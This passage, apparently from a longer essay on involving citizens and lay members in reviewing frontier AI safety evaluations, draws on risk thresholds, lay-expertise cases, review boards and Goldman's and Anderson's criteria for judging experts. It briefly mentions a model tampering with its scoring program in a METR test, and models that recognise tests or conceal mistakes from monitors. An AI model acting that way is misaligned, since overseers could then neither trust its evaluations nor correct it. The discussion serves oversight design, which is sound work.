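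Developers' own documents contain even less public input. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators when setting its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. The table shows the scores on that criterion and on two others about how clearly the company states its tolerance.

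| Developer | Tolerance described in words | Tolerance given with a probability | Public or regulators consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
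| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's 10 per cent is generous, because Stelling and colleagues awarded it for references to "relevant high-quality research" and to information shared through industry forums, neither of which is public consultation. The scores cover only what companies promise in their frameworks, so OpenAI scores zero even though it took part in the 2023 exercise. Anthropic's scores are for a policy it replaced in February 2026.

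The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a meeting where AI developers, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed these thresholds. The participants accepted that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which involves many value judgements that a precise probability can hide. They wanted the public to help set thresholds, alongside governments, developers, civil society and academia.

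### Turning a citizens' limit into a test

Suppose an assembly decides that no company may release a model that poses a "serious risk of mass harm". A specialist can't test for that until someone defines the phrase more precisely.

Lawmakers and AI companies set different thresholds for mass harm. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A biological attack that killed 200 people would meet the first two thresholds but fall well short of OpenAI's.

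"Serious risk" needs a probability. The US aviation regulator, for example, wants the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to the OECD. None of the 12 developers has published anything comparable. Some participants at the OECD's meeting thought AI was too new and too general in its uses for such figures, and others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began discussing thresholds. An AI threshold would also need a unit, because one chance in a million per model is a very different limit from one in a million per year or per user.

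Once the citizens have set a numerical limit, specialists must connect it to something they can measure. Suppose the assembly accepts at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack killing 1,000 people. The specialists estimate that 100 people a year would seriously try to use the model for this. Its safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, so one gets through. If that person has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the yearly risk is one in 1,000, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, or 99 per cent if only ten people a year tried.

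Testers can roughly measure how often safeguards fail, but not how many people will attempt a massacre next year. In this example, whether the model passes depends on that guess. The experts in the survey agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23). They were exactly neutral on whether a system that exceeds a threshold for the probability and severity of harm should automatically stay off the market. Schuett and colleagues attribute this neutrality mainly to the unreliable estimates.

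Developers mostly skip the calculation and name an ability that seems dangerous, such as giving a novice "meaningful uplift" towards a weapon. This is easier to test, but the link to the harm people wanted to avoid can get lost. Stelling and colleagues looked for reasoning that a company's ability thresholds and required safeguards together keep the remaining risk below its stated tolerance. No company scored above 50 per cent, and half scored 10 per cent or less. They also found clauses in OpenAI's framework and in Anthropic's since-replaced policy that let the company judge its safeguards against what competitors do. An assembly that had set a fixed limit would presumably object to thresholds and safeguards that let the limit loosen whenever a competitor was careless.

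Turning citizens' values into tests can lose some of what they meant, even when nobody has an interest in losing it. After the 2023 exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project turned the worry about over-reliance into a three-part definition that evaluators could use: people taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's answers uncritically, and neglecting other sources of information. An evaluator could test the second part by inserting errors into a model's answers and counting how many users notice. But one of the six participants who later met OpenAI expected AI to make better decisions than people do, and feared that governments and others would rely on it until people lost control over their own lives. Counting missed errors would not detect this danger, which grows as models make fewer errors.

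Someone besides the developer has to check how the citizens' limits are translated into thresholds. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They favoured accredited third parties for verifying whether a system has crossed a threshold. But an accredited auditor could confirm that a model scored below the threshold without asking whether the threshold still reflected what the citizens intended.

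The citizens could check part of it. Specialists could bring back a few cases near the boundary, such as an attack that kills 60 people or a cyberattack that kills nobody but closes hospitals for a month, and ask which ones the assembly had meant to rule out. They could also explain in plain words what a model could do and still pass. The Collective Intelligence Project took a small step in this direction when it used the meeting with OpenAI to get participants' reactions to its recommendations, though these participants were six volunteers out of 1,000 people.

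Checking the risk estimate is harder. Citizens can ask where the figure of 100 would-be attackers came from, but few could say whether 10 or 1,000 would be more realistic. Two teams of specialists could calculate the risk separately and publish both results, which would bring in some of the competition that Christiano relies on. If one team put the yearly risk at one in 1,000 and the other at one in a million, the model would fail the assembly's test on the first estimate and pass on the second. The assembly would then have to say whether a company may release a model while the specialists disagree, which its original statement did not address.

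## The case for lay members on expert review panels

When citizens set a limit and hand it to specialists, they see few of the choices the specialists make in turning it into a test. Lay members of a mixed panel would help check those choices.

In arguing for deference, Hardwig assumes that the layperson has no evidence of her own. Supporters of mixed panels dispute this. They argue that outsiders notice assumptions that everyone trained in the field has learned to take for granted, and that some outsiders know facts about the matter under test that the specialists don't. These claims draw on two classic studies, one about sheep and the other about AIDS drugs.

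### What farmers and patients knew

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June, the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there and expected the restrictions to last about three weeks. On some farms they lasted for decades. Government scientists had assumed that the caesium would soon bind to the soil, as it does in clay. In the acid, peaty soil of the uplands it stayed mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating the contaminated grass.

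The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the affected farmers for *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). He describes an experiment in which scientists spread bentonite, an absorbent clay, on fenced plots of hillside to see whether it reduced contamination in the sheep kept there. The farmers said that hill sheep were used to open ground and would lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the results. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason, without acknowledging the farmers' warning. Officials also suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said the animals wouldn't eat.

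The farmers knew about sheep and grazing, which mattered because an experiment on contaminated sheep depends on how sheep behave. Scientists worked out the mistake about the soil, though people sometimes say the farmers corrected the radiation science.

The sociologist Steven Epstein studied American AIDS activists in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995). In the late 1980s, many researchers testing AIDS drugs wanted "clean" trials that excluded patients who were taking other medicines, because a second drug makes it hard to tell which one worked. The activists, many of whom had the disease, pointed out that desperate patients had reasons to cheat. Some hid their other medicines to enrol, and others pooled their pills with fellow participants so that nobody would get only the placebo. A trial that looked clean on paper could therefore produce muddled data, and its results would apply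 poorly to ordinary patients, who took several drugs at once.

Leading activists also taught themselves virology and statistics, and they found allies among statisticians who already favoured trials closer to everyday treatment. The activists eventually won seats on the committees that oversaw AIDS trials for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research. Because they had studied the subject for years, with their own or their friends' lives at stake, they are a poor guide to what someone could do after a weekend's briefing.

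### Experience has to bear on the question

Harry Collins and Robert Evans accept both cases in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), but they reject the phrase "lay expertise". In their view, the Cumbrian farmers were experts on hill sheep without certificates. The farmers could improve the experiment because of what they had learned at work, and a Cumbrian shopkeeper could not have done the same just by being a member of the public. Experience does not always amount to expertise either, since someone may draw up horoscopes for 30 years without learning anything that helps an astronomer.

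Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is the skill to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough command of the field's language to talk usefully with the people who do that work. A lay member who acquired interactional expertise could question an evaluator closely but could not design the evaluation.

This limit changes who should sit on a panel. A lottery makes sense for a panel meant to represent the population, but lay members included for what they know must be chosen for experience relevant to the particular evaluation. The right people for one model test may have nothing to contribute to the next.

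Wynne replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans take the question as given before asking who is qualified to answer it. In Cumbria, the scientists asked how fast caesium would leave the sheep, while the farmers also needed to know how to keep their farms going in the meantime. His objection also applies to AI. If an evaluator decides to test whether a chatbot gives out dangerous facts, people who have become dependent on chatbots will have no relevant experience, but only because the test doesn't cover dependence.

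### How existing panels seat outsiders

American research ethics boards, formally called institutional review boards, have included non-scientists for decades. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), each board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are non-scientific and one with no tie to the institution. The rule doesn't bar one person from filling both places, and it doesn't specify who appoints the members. In practice the institution usually appoints them, and the board often reviews that same institution's research.

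The non-scientist has a full vote, but specialists whom the board invites for extra expertise do not vote. Except in expedited reviews, the board can act only if a majority of its members attend, including at least one non-scientist. A project passes if most of those present approve it, so if only three members of a five-person board attend, two scientists can approve a study over the non-scientist's objection.

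It is also unclear who counts as a non-scientist. According to the US health department's *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist*, two federal agencies with almost identical rules define the term differently in their guidance. Many non-scientists also see their job narrowly. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* surveyed 28 of them, and 89 per cent replied. Nearly three-quarters thought their primary duty was to review the consent form, which explains a study to the people taking part. The equivalent on an AI panel would be checking that a system card is clear, which is useful but leaves the evaluation behind it unexamined.

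Institutional biosafety committees have the subject matter closest to AI evaluation. They review research with engineered genetic material, which includes checking a scientist's own judgement of how dangerous an experiment is and how much containment it needs. The documents they review are technical. Under NIH's guidelines, the scientist's registration document covers the source of the genetic material, the host organism and the planned containment.

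According to a self-assessment form from NIH (2014), a committee must have at least five members who can together assess the safety of the research. At least two members, who represent the surrounding community, must have no other affiliation with the institution. Under guidance from NIH (2011), these community members must be local to the laboratory, where an escaped organism would reach people first, even if an outside organisation runs the committee from far away. The institution picks them. At UNT Health, a Texas university, the vice-president for research appoints every committee member for three years and can reappoint them repeatedly.

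Unaffiliated members need not be lay people, however. The guidelines suggest public health officials and people active in medical or environmental concerns as community members, and a local retired microbiologist would also qualify. So the existing body that most resembles a panel on dangerous AI abilities does not reserve any of its seats for outsiders without technical training.

A US defence programme brought citizens further into the technical work. According to the National Academies, Congress told the Department of Defense in the 1990s to demonstrate at least two alternatives to burning old chemical munitions, and blocked money for incinerators in Kentucky and Colorado until the department had assessed the results. The manager of the resulting programme, Assembled Chemical Weapons Assessment, had a neutral mediator convene a group of 35 interested people, called the Dialogue, to take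 part in every phase. The manager also set up a four-member Citizens' Advisory Technical Team, which worked directly with the programme's technical staff and reported to the Dialogue and to citizens' groups.

This arrangement solved a practical problem that ethics boards do not address. Thirty-five people can't all follow a series of engineering tests, but four can, and the rest can question them about the tests. The Department of Defense still submitted the assessment to Congress, so the four citizens worked beside the specialists without sharing the final decision. In a later report on the Kentucky plant, the National Academies note that public involvement has been regarded as critical to the programme from its beginning. That judgement covers the whole programme and does not separate the team's contribution from the Dialogue's.

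The Cancer Council NSW, an Australian cancer charity, uses a different design. *From inclusion to independence* (Saunders, Girgis and colleagues, 2008) describes how the charity gave cancer survivors and patients' relatives two days of training to review research funding applications. Each lay reviewer leads the discussion of two or three applications, working from plain-language summaries and a glossary. After scientific reviewers have judged the methods, the panel scores how much a project could help people, how soon, and whether everyone who could benefit would get access. An oversight committee then gives the two rankings equal weight. When the rankings differ sharply, a group of trained lay reviewers and researchers discusses the difference.

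The charity's lay reviewers have real influence because it does not ask them to do technical review. Lay members already play a similar role in medical AI research. *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* describes lay representatives on the committees that control access to medical research databases, which developers use to train AI. These representatives help decide who may use patients' data, but have no say in whether the finished system is safe.

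### Five places for the public in an AI evaluation

The most developed argument about AI itself comes from Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*. J. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights cases. They identify five parts of a quantitative evaluation that public involvement can improve, which HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) explains briefly:

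- **Equipoise.** People who disagree commit themselves to a shared process and accept its outcome. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, this would have meant agreeing before the first run how to score a model that tampers with the scoring program.
- **Explanation.** People help work out how and why a system reaches its outputs.
- **Measurement.** They check that a number stands for the thing it is supposed to stand for. A hospital that uses falling costs as a sign of better health will go wrong if costs fall because sick patients have stopped coming.
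- **Inference.** They help to spot where biased data has led to a biased prediction.
- **Interpretation.** They help decide what a finding means for the people it affects.

Price's main example concerns measurement. The Chicago police published summaries of complaints against officers but for a long time withheld the complaints themselves. A journalism organisation, the Invisible Institute, sued and got the full texts, a large unsorted collection. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025) describes how hundreds of volunteers read complaints in groups and sorted them by hand. Two data specialists then trained a machine learning model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the rest.

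The volunteers found that the police had often played down complaints. They classed as sexual assault or rape some incidents that the police summaries had labelled as something more routine, such as an improper search. If the specialists had trained their model on the police labels, it would have repeated the understatement across the whole collection and still scored as accurate when tested against those labels. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that the police had not responded to reports of missing persons. Two researchers followed this up in an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

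This is good evidence that lay readers can improve the data a model depends on, but weaker evidence that they should sit on review panels. The volunteers supplied labels and did not judge an evaluation. Much of their contribution came from reading the original complaints, which an independent specialist with the same access might also have done. Price chose the example to support her case, and her organisation worked on the project.

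The general evidence is also limited. The systematic review *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools for cancer* found that most studies of patient involvement measured whether people considered a tool usable or acceptable. Few examined fairness or accountability, and the review found little evidence that involvement had influenced decisions about safety.

### A chatbot and its distressed users

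Mixed panels are most useful when an evaluation concerns people's everyday interactions with a system. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot harms people in emotional distress. The evaluators write 200 messages in which a user mentions suicide, and count how often the chatbot responds with both sympathy and a crisis line number. It does so 196 times, and they conclude that it handles distress safely.

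Someone who has relied on a chatbot for support through a difficult period might see problems that the evaluators missed. People in distress may not mention suicide. They may talk for three hours about a job or a former partner, come back the next night, and learn which phrases trigger the crisis message so that they can avoid them. The message can feel like a rejection. A test of single messages would not show any of this. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project argues in *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* that most evaluations miss how models perform in actual use, such as therapy conversations that last for hours.

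In Matias and Price's scheme, this is first a failure of measurement, because the score counts correct replies but the developer wanted to know about harm. The lay member could also help interpret results. If fewer users mention suicide, for example, they might feel better, or they might have learned to keep quiet about it. Before the next round of tests, panel members could agree on equipoise, for instance by deciding what result over a month of conversations would lead them all to call the model unsafe.

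The former user passes Collins and Evans's test, but she knows only what happened to her and perhaps to a few friends, not how common it is. People whom a chatbot helped would describe different experiences, and so would people it harmed too badly for them to join a panel. Her account gives the evaluators something to test, but they still have to run long conversations and find out how often the problem occurs.

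*Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024), which draws on a study of data privacy in rural Togo, recommends listing the kinds of experience an evaluation needs, comparing them with the kinds already represented, and seeking out people with the experience that is missing. For the chatbot, the list might include the experience of teenagers, people who live alone, and parents who found the conversations afterwards. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* goes further than giving community members a seat on a panel, and argues that in healthcare AI they should have real authority over the criteria, the measures of success and the decision to deploy.

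### A test of help with biological weapons

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model helps novices with the laboratory skills needed to make a pathogen. They give a harmless practice task to 40 people with no biology training. Half may use the model, and the rest may use only an internet search. Four people in the model group complete the task, compared with two in the search group. The evaluators conclude that the model gives no meaningful help.

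The central question is whether success at the practice task predicts success with a real pathogen, and almost no member of the public has experience relevant to it. Hardwig's argument applies almost fully here.

Lay members could still check the wording of the conclusion. Twice as many people succeeded with the model as without it, but with groups of 20 that difference could easily be due to chance. A trial this small could also miss a real doubling. "We could not detect any help" is therefore a fair summary, but "the model gives no meaningful help" is a stronger claim than the trial can support. A careful reader can tell the two apart once someone explains what a small sample can and can't detect.

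Lay members could also question who the novices were and how they behaved. If the novices had two afternoons and a small fee, a lay member might ask whether a person set on mass murder would give up so soon. Some lay members would have relevant experience of the non-scientific steps in an attack. A hospital purchasing clerk, for example, may know whether suppliers check who is ordering, which matters if the evaluators assumed that an attacker would struggle to get materials.

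A specialist in statistics or security could also raise most of these points, and might do it better. For a test like this one, the argument from special knowledge therefore only weakly supports a lay seat, and supporters of the seat have to rely more on the claim that specialists stop noticing their own assumptions. Biosafety committees reserve seats for the community for a different reason, which is that neighbours would bear the consequences of an accident. That reasoning is harder to apply to AI. A model released worldwide could help an attacker anywhere, so no particular community has an obvious claim to the two seats.

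The power to require a written answer would be more useful to lay members than a vote. One or two lay members on a panel of biologists would lose any vote on a point of biology, and probably should. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, ethics boards already have to give researchers written reasons when they reject a project. A mixed panel on AI could adopt the same duty towards its lay members, so that it could not approve the evaluation until the specialists had explained in writing why 40 novices were enough.

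## The case for citizens' panels that question the experts

A citizens' panel questions specialists and then, unlike a mixed panel, reaches its verdict without them. Its members don't redo the analysis. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model recognised that it was being tested, the panel tries to work out which evaluator has answered the other's arguments, much as a jury does with opposing medical witnesses.

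Hardwig's advice to defer to experts is of little help when the experts contradict each other. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two disagreeing experts. He was writing about expertise in general, so the AI examples that follow apply his ideas to a new case.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric ones, which a novice can check, and esoteric ones, which she can't. For example, anyone who can see the log can check the statement "We ran the task ten times," but a novice can't check "Ten runs are enough for a task like this." Most of an expert's important premises are esoteric, and the novice usually can't tell how well they support the conclusion either. She therefore has to look for indirect signs that one expert knows more than another.

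A novice can judge experts partly by how they argue. Suppose an evaluator rebuts every problem a critic raises with a test, and the critic never answers the rebuttals. A novice who can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct can still see that they go unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable but inconclusive sign that the evaluator has greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached expert can give those too. The method also requires an opponent who is willing to attack. If both experts depend on the same developer, they may both leave out the objection that would hurt the developer most, and the evaluation would then look stronger than it is.

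A novice can also ask how many other experts agree, and Goldman uses probability to show why a head count can mislead. Suppose a panel is evenly undecided about whether a model is safe. An evaluator reports that it is. This evaluator would say so 90 per cent of the time about a safe model and 30 per cent of the time about an unsafe one, so the report is three times as likely if the model is safe. The panel's confidence should rise from 50 to 75 per cent. A second evaluator of the same quality, working separately, would raise it to 90 per cent. But if the second evaluator just repeats whatever the first one says, confidence should stay at 75 per cent. The extra weight of the second report depends on this ratio:

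P(second says "safe" | first says "safe", model is safe) ÷ P(second says "safe" | first says "safe", model is unsafe)

If the second evaluator agrees with the first 95 per cent of the time when the first is right and 80 per cent of the time when the first is wrong, the ratio of the two is about 1.19, and confidence rises only to 78 per cent. Evaluators who share a funder, tools and a source of access are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which brings the ratio closer to 1, so five of their reports may provide little more evidence than a single report. Goldman accepts that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

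Goldman's third kind of evidence is what other experts think of two rival experts, including their degrees and other credentials. He treats this as another form of agreement, because people award a credential when the candidate has mastered the methods and accepted the basic facts that they consider fundamental. AI evaluation has few formal qualifications. If a specialist's reputation rests mainly on having worked for a leading developer, the people vouching for her may share her employer's assumptions.

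Interests and biases come fourth, and they are often the easiest for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also have picked more promising drugs to study, so bias might not explain the whole gap. A conflict of interest helps a panel choose between two experts when only one of them has it. If the industry pays both, the panel has a reason to trust each of them less, but this doesn't help it choose between them.

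The last kind is the expert's track record. A claim that a novice can't check today may become checkable later, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse and everyone can see whether it happens. An evaluator who predicted in writing how a model would behave after release would build such a record. It would provide little evidence about rare disasters, though, since an evaluator who badly underestimates them can go for years without a visible failure. Control over publication also keeps outsiders from seeing the full record. They can't count how often Transluce has been right or wrong about OpenAI's internal models, for example.

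*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects to the whole approach. It grants that novices would do badly at settling the disputed question themselves, which is why Goldman has them assess the experts instead. But it doubts that assessing the experts can reliably lead novices to a better justified judgement, and it proposes giving up the problem. This is a serious worry for someone reading two conflicting reports at home. A panel is somewhat better placed, because it can put one expert's point to the other, ask for documents and ask further questions the next day. It can also report that it was unable to choose between the experts.

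### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) is more optimistic. Anderson, also a philosopher, argues that policies based on complex science can be democratically legitimate even when citizens can't assess the science, as long as they can reliably judge the scientists and how far those scientists agree. She proposes four things to look at when making these "second-order" assessments.

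Citizens should first consider expertise, which Anderson ranks on a scale. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, and scientists with a related skill, such as a statistician judging a field's use of statistics. Active researchers in the field and its recognised leaders are at the top. Citizens should then consider honesty. Warning signs include a funder with a stake in the answer, plagiarism, invented data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.

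The third criterion is epistemic responsibility, meaning whether experts expose their work to criticism and respond to it. In Anderson's imaginary example, someone who denies evolution says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the original claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't responded to the evidence. The final criterion is consensus among the experts who pass the other tests. Until those experts agree, Anderson thinks laypeople should suspend judgement.

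She applied the criteria to global warming and found that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could use them easily. Even in that case, some of the checks look demanding, because spotting invented data or surveying a scientific literature takes training most people never get. A panel could, however, have staff to do it.

Frontier AI is a much harder case than climate change, which thousands of scientists study at universities and institutes worldwide. Where a few companies supply most of the money or access, a ranking by grants and publications will favour the people those companies have supported. The honesty test will flag nearly everyone, because an evaluator who refuses to share data may be evasive or may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and outsiders cannot tell which. Agreement among evaluators who all relied on the developer's information counts for less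 under Goldman's arithmetic.

Anderson's advice to suspend judgement is useful in a technical review because a panel only has to decide whether the evaluation supports its conclusion, not whether the model is safe. "The developer has not shown this" is a complete answer to that question. Even if the specialists disagree about the model, the panel can still see that the published conclusion is stated with more certainty than their disagreement allows.

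### From a court of scientists to a jury of citizens

The idea of putting disagreeing experts before a court predates this philosophical debate. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" in 1967, and in 1976 he led a White House advisory task force that worked out a design. The press called the proposed institution the science court.

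Kantrowitz wanted the court to rule on disputed facts and leave policy to politicians. Each side would have an advocate, who would list its factual claims. The other side would accept or challenge each claim, and the hearing would deal with those still in dispute. Advocates could cross-examine each other. The judges would be capable scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute, and they would publish their conclusions and how uncertain they were.

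The court was never fully tested. Minnesota's governor offered one to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line, but the two sides could not agree on its terms. Critics also doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the values in a question such as "Is the line safe?"

In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were arguing over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different species. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city set up a review board of ordinary citizens, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months, then allowed the research under safeguards much like those that scientists had recommended at a conference the year before.

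The board showed that laypeople could follow a long technical dispute and reach a workable decision. It is less clear why the board agreed with the scientists. Its members may have weighed the evidence and found the scientists' safeguards sound, or they may have had little choice but to adopt the only detailed proposal.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk combined the two ideas in her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021). She keeps Kantrowitz's adversarial hearing but replaces his scientific judges with a jury of citizens, who consider a policy question that depends on disputed science. In her view, expert committees tend to present a common position that hides uncertainty, minority views and the assumptions behind a finding. Experts who must argue against each other in front of outsiders have a reason to reveal them.

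Pamuk's jury would have a wider task than technical review. Applied to AI, it might decide whether a company should release a model given what the evaluators found. A citizens' panel reviewing the evaluation would judge only whether the findings are sound.

### How a panel would work

Suppose a developer reports that its new model does not hide its mistakes from the people monitoring it. An outside evaluator has tested the claim and agrees, but a university researcher thinks the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

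The organisers would first choose about 20 people by lot, correcting for age, education and so on, as the Swiss assembly on AI did. Anyone who works for an AI company or has money in one would be ineligible.

The members would then spend a day or two learning what the model is and how the tests worked. The organisers would give them a narrow question, such as "Does the evidence support the claim that this model does not conceal its mistakes?" Both sides would see the briefing in advance and could object to it, since whoever writes the briefing and chooses the witnesses can steer the result.

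The panel should have a say in choosing witnesses. In the consensus conferences that Denmark's technology board began holding in the 1980s, a lay panel spent its preparatory weekends writing its own questions, then helped choose the experts who would answer them. In a review of an AI safety evaluation, the organisers might propose the developer's chief tester, the outside evaluator and a university researcher. A panel member might ask for a fourth witness who has seen the model used in an ordinary office.

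The witnesses would question one another before the panel questions them. Suppose the evaluator says that in 40 of 1,000 runs the model mentioned being tested, and that it behaved just as well in the other 960. The researcher replies that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A panel member then asks the evaluator what evidence could settle the matter. The evaluator says she would compare the test runs with records of ordinary use, which she requested from the developer but did not get.

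The panel members didn't need to know how a language model works to ask that question. The answer is exoteric in Goldman's sense, because laypeople can check whether the developer handed over the records. The answer also matters a good deal to the verdict, since the claim was about how the model behaves in general and the evidence covers only its behavior in tests.

After the hearing, the panel would deliberate in private with a facilitator and no witnesses. If members needed a technical point explained again, they could send the question to both sides in writing, so that neither side could have the last word without the other knowing. They would then write their findings, including any dissent. Seventeen of the 20 members might conclude that the evidence supports the claim under test conditions but not in ordinary use, while the other three think it doesn't support the claim in either case.

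The developer would have to reply publicly to the panel's criticisms by a fixed date. It could run any comparison the panel found missing, narrow the claim in the system card or explain why it will do neither. Without this duty, it could ignore the criticisms. The panel wouldn't need a veto, because its job is to test whether the evaluation's conclusion follows from the evidence. If the developer left a precise criticism unanswered, regulators and customers would have reason to doubt the evaluation.

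The example is easier than many real cases would be, because an expert openly disagreed with the evaluation and a layperson could understand the decisive gap. If the mistake had been in the scoring program and no witness had noticed it, the panel would almost certainly have missed it too.

### Advisers for the panel

One remedy is to give the panel an independent adviser, a specialist whom the lay reviewers choose and who answers to them. France's nuclear industry has some of the longest experience with such arrangements.

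Each large French nuclear site has a local information commission. At least half of its members are local elected officials, and the others come from environmental groups, trade unions, business and the professions. Under a 2006 law, the commissions can pay for their own expert studies and environmental measurements. Well before that, the commission at Fessenheim, in Alsace, had brought in outside scientists to examine the reactors' ten-yearly inspections. Some were members of GSIEN, a group that was often critical of the nuclear industry.

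These inspections are part of a periodic safety review in which the operator, EDF, must justify running a reactor for another ten years. For decades the state's technical institute, IRSN, assessed EDF's case and advised the regulator, which made the decision. The fourth review of the 900-megawatt reactors, France's oldest operating design, was especially contentious because it concerned running them past 40 years. The commissions' national federation, IRSN and the regulator therefore set up a technical dialogue on the review. While IRSN's engineers were still assessing EDF's case, they explained the safety questions to commission members and heard their questions and concerns.

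An AI panel might most want to copy the French commissions' timing. Questions asked before the specialists finish can still change what they examine, whereas questions about a published report mostly lead them to defend it. The commissions also had years to learn the subject, and their federation has its own scientific committee to help them.

IRSN's engineers, however, worked for the state, and the commissions had no part in choosing them, so they were not independent advisers. The outside scientists at Fessenheim fit that description much better. The distinction became more important in January 2025, when France merged IRSN with the regulator. The experts who explain a safety assessment to the commissions now work for the body that rules on it. The commissions also differ from a citizens' panel because their members are not chosen by lot and some know a great deal about reactors.

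Hardwig's point about second opinions applies to the adviser too if the members adopt her opinion. But she can also suggest questions, such as how the evaluator checked the scoring program. Everyone can then hear whether the evaluator has an answer and whether the critic accepts it. The members still depend on her to know what to ask, but they don't have to take her word for the answers.

Such a person would be hard to find in AI, where many people who know frontier models well have worked for a developer or need one's cooperation. A panel might do better with specialists from just outside the field, whom Anderson places in the middle of her scale. A medical statistician or an aviation accident investigator would know less about language models but could spot a weak comparison or an untested assumption, and would probably have no reason to please an AI company.

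### The People's Panel on AI

Britain's People's Panel on AI, which met around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, came closer to this model than most public exercises on AI. Connected by Data, the campaign group that organised the panel, got the idea partly from the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, according to its account, *People's Panel on AI*. In the Oregon review, a group of voters questions the supporters and opponents of a ballot measure and writes a short assessment for other voters.

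The panel had 12 members, who spent more than 15 hours learning about AI and eight hours deliberating. They met first on Zoom and then for four days in London. Their main subject was the AI Fringe, a series of public events alongside the summit. They attended its sessions, tried generative AI tools, talked one to one with scientists and followed the news from the summit. On the Friday they presented recommendations to government, industry, academia and civil society.

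The members heard experts discuss AI's promise and dangers, and their early questions were about public trust, privacy and the data that companies use to train models. Their "verdict", as the organisers called it, was about how society should govern AI. None of this was technical review, since nobody gave the members a safety evaluation or brought in two specialists who disagreed about one.

Connected by Data concluded that the panel had shown that this kind of review is feasible, useful and worthwhile, and urged the organisers of future summits to let mini-publics "observe, interrogate and publicly review AI debates and decisions". The claim of feasibility seems fair, since twelve people with no special training took in several days of expert discussion and produced recommendations on schedule. But the panel was given no question with a checkable answer, so its work can't show whether its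 members would have recognised a weak evaluation.

A pilot project with a similar name, the People's Panel for AI, dealt with more specific systems. Its organisers recruited laypeople through roadshows in community centres and gave them two days of training, which included a method for thinking through the consequences of a new technology. Businesses and researchers then presented their ideas at four sessions and responded to the members' questions and concerns. The members examined the ethical consequences of particular products rather than test results.

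### An assembly as a witness

In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a different role for citizens in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They discuss how rival companies and governments could slow AI development together when none trusts the others to slow down.

Landemore and Tang compare the race to develop AI to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves only if he fears that someone else will. Suppose that his share of the stag is worth ten and the hare is worth four. Staying is better, on average, if he thinks the chance that everyone else will stay is above 40 per cent. Below that, he leaves, and the stag escapes. The stag represents a pace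 of development slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents the temporary lead that a company or country can gain by racing ahead.

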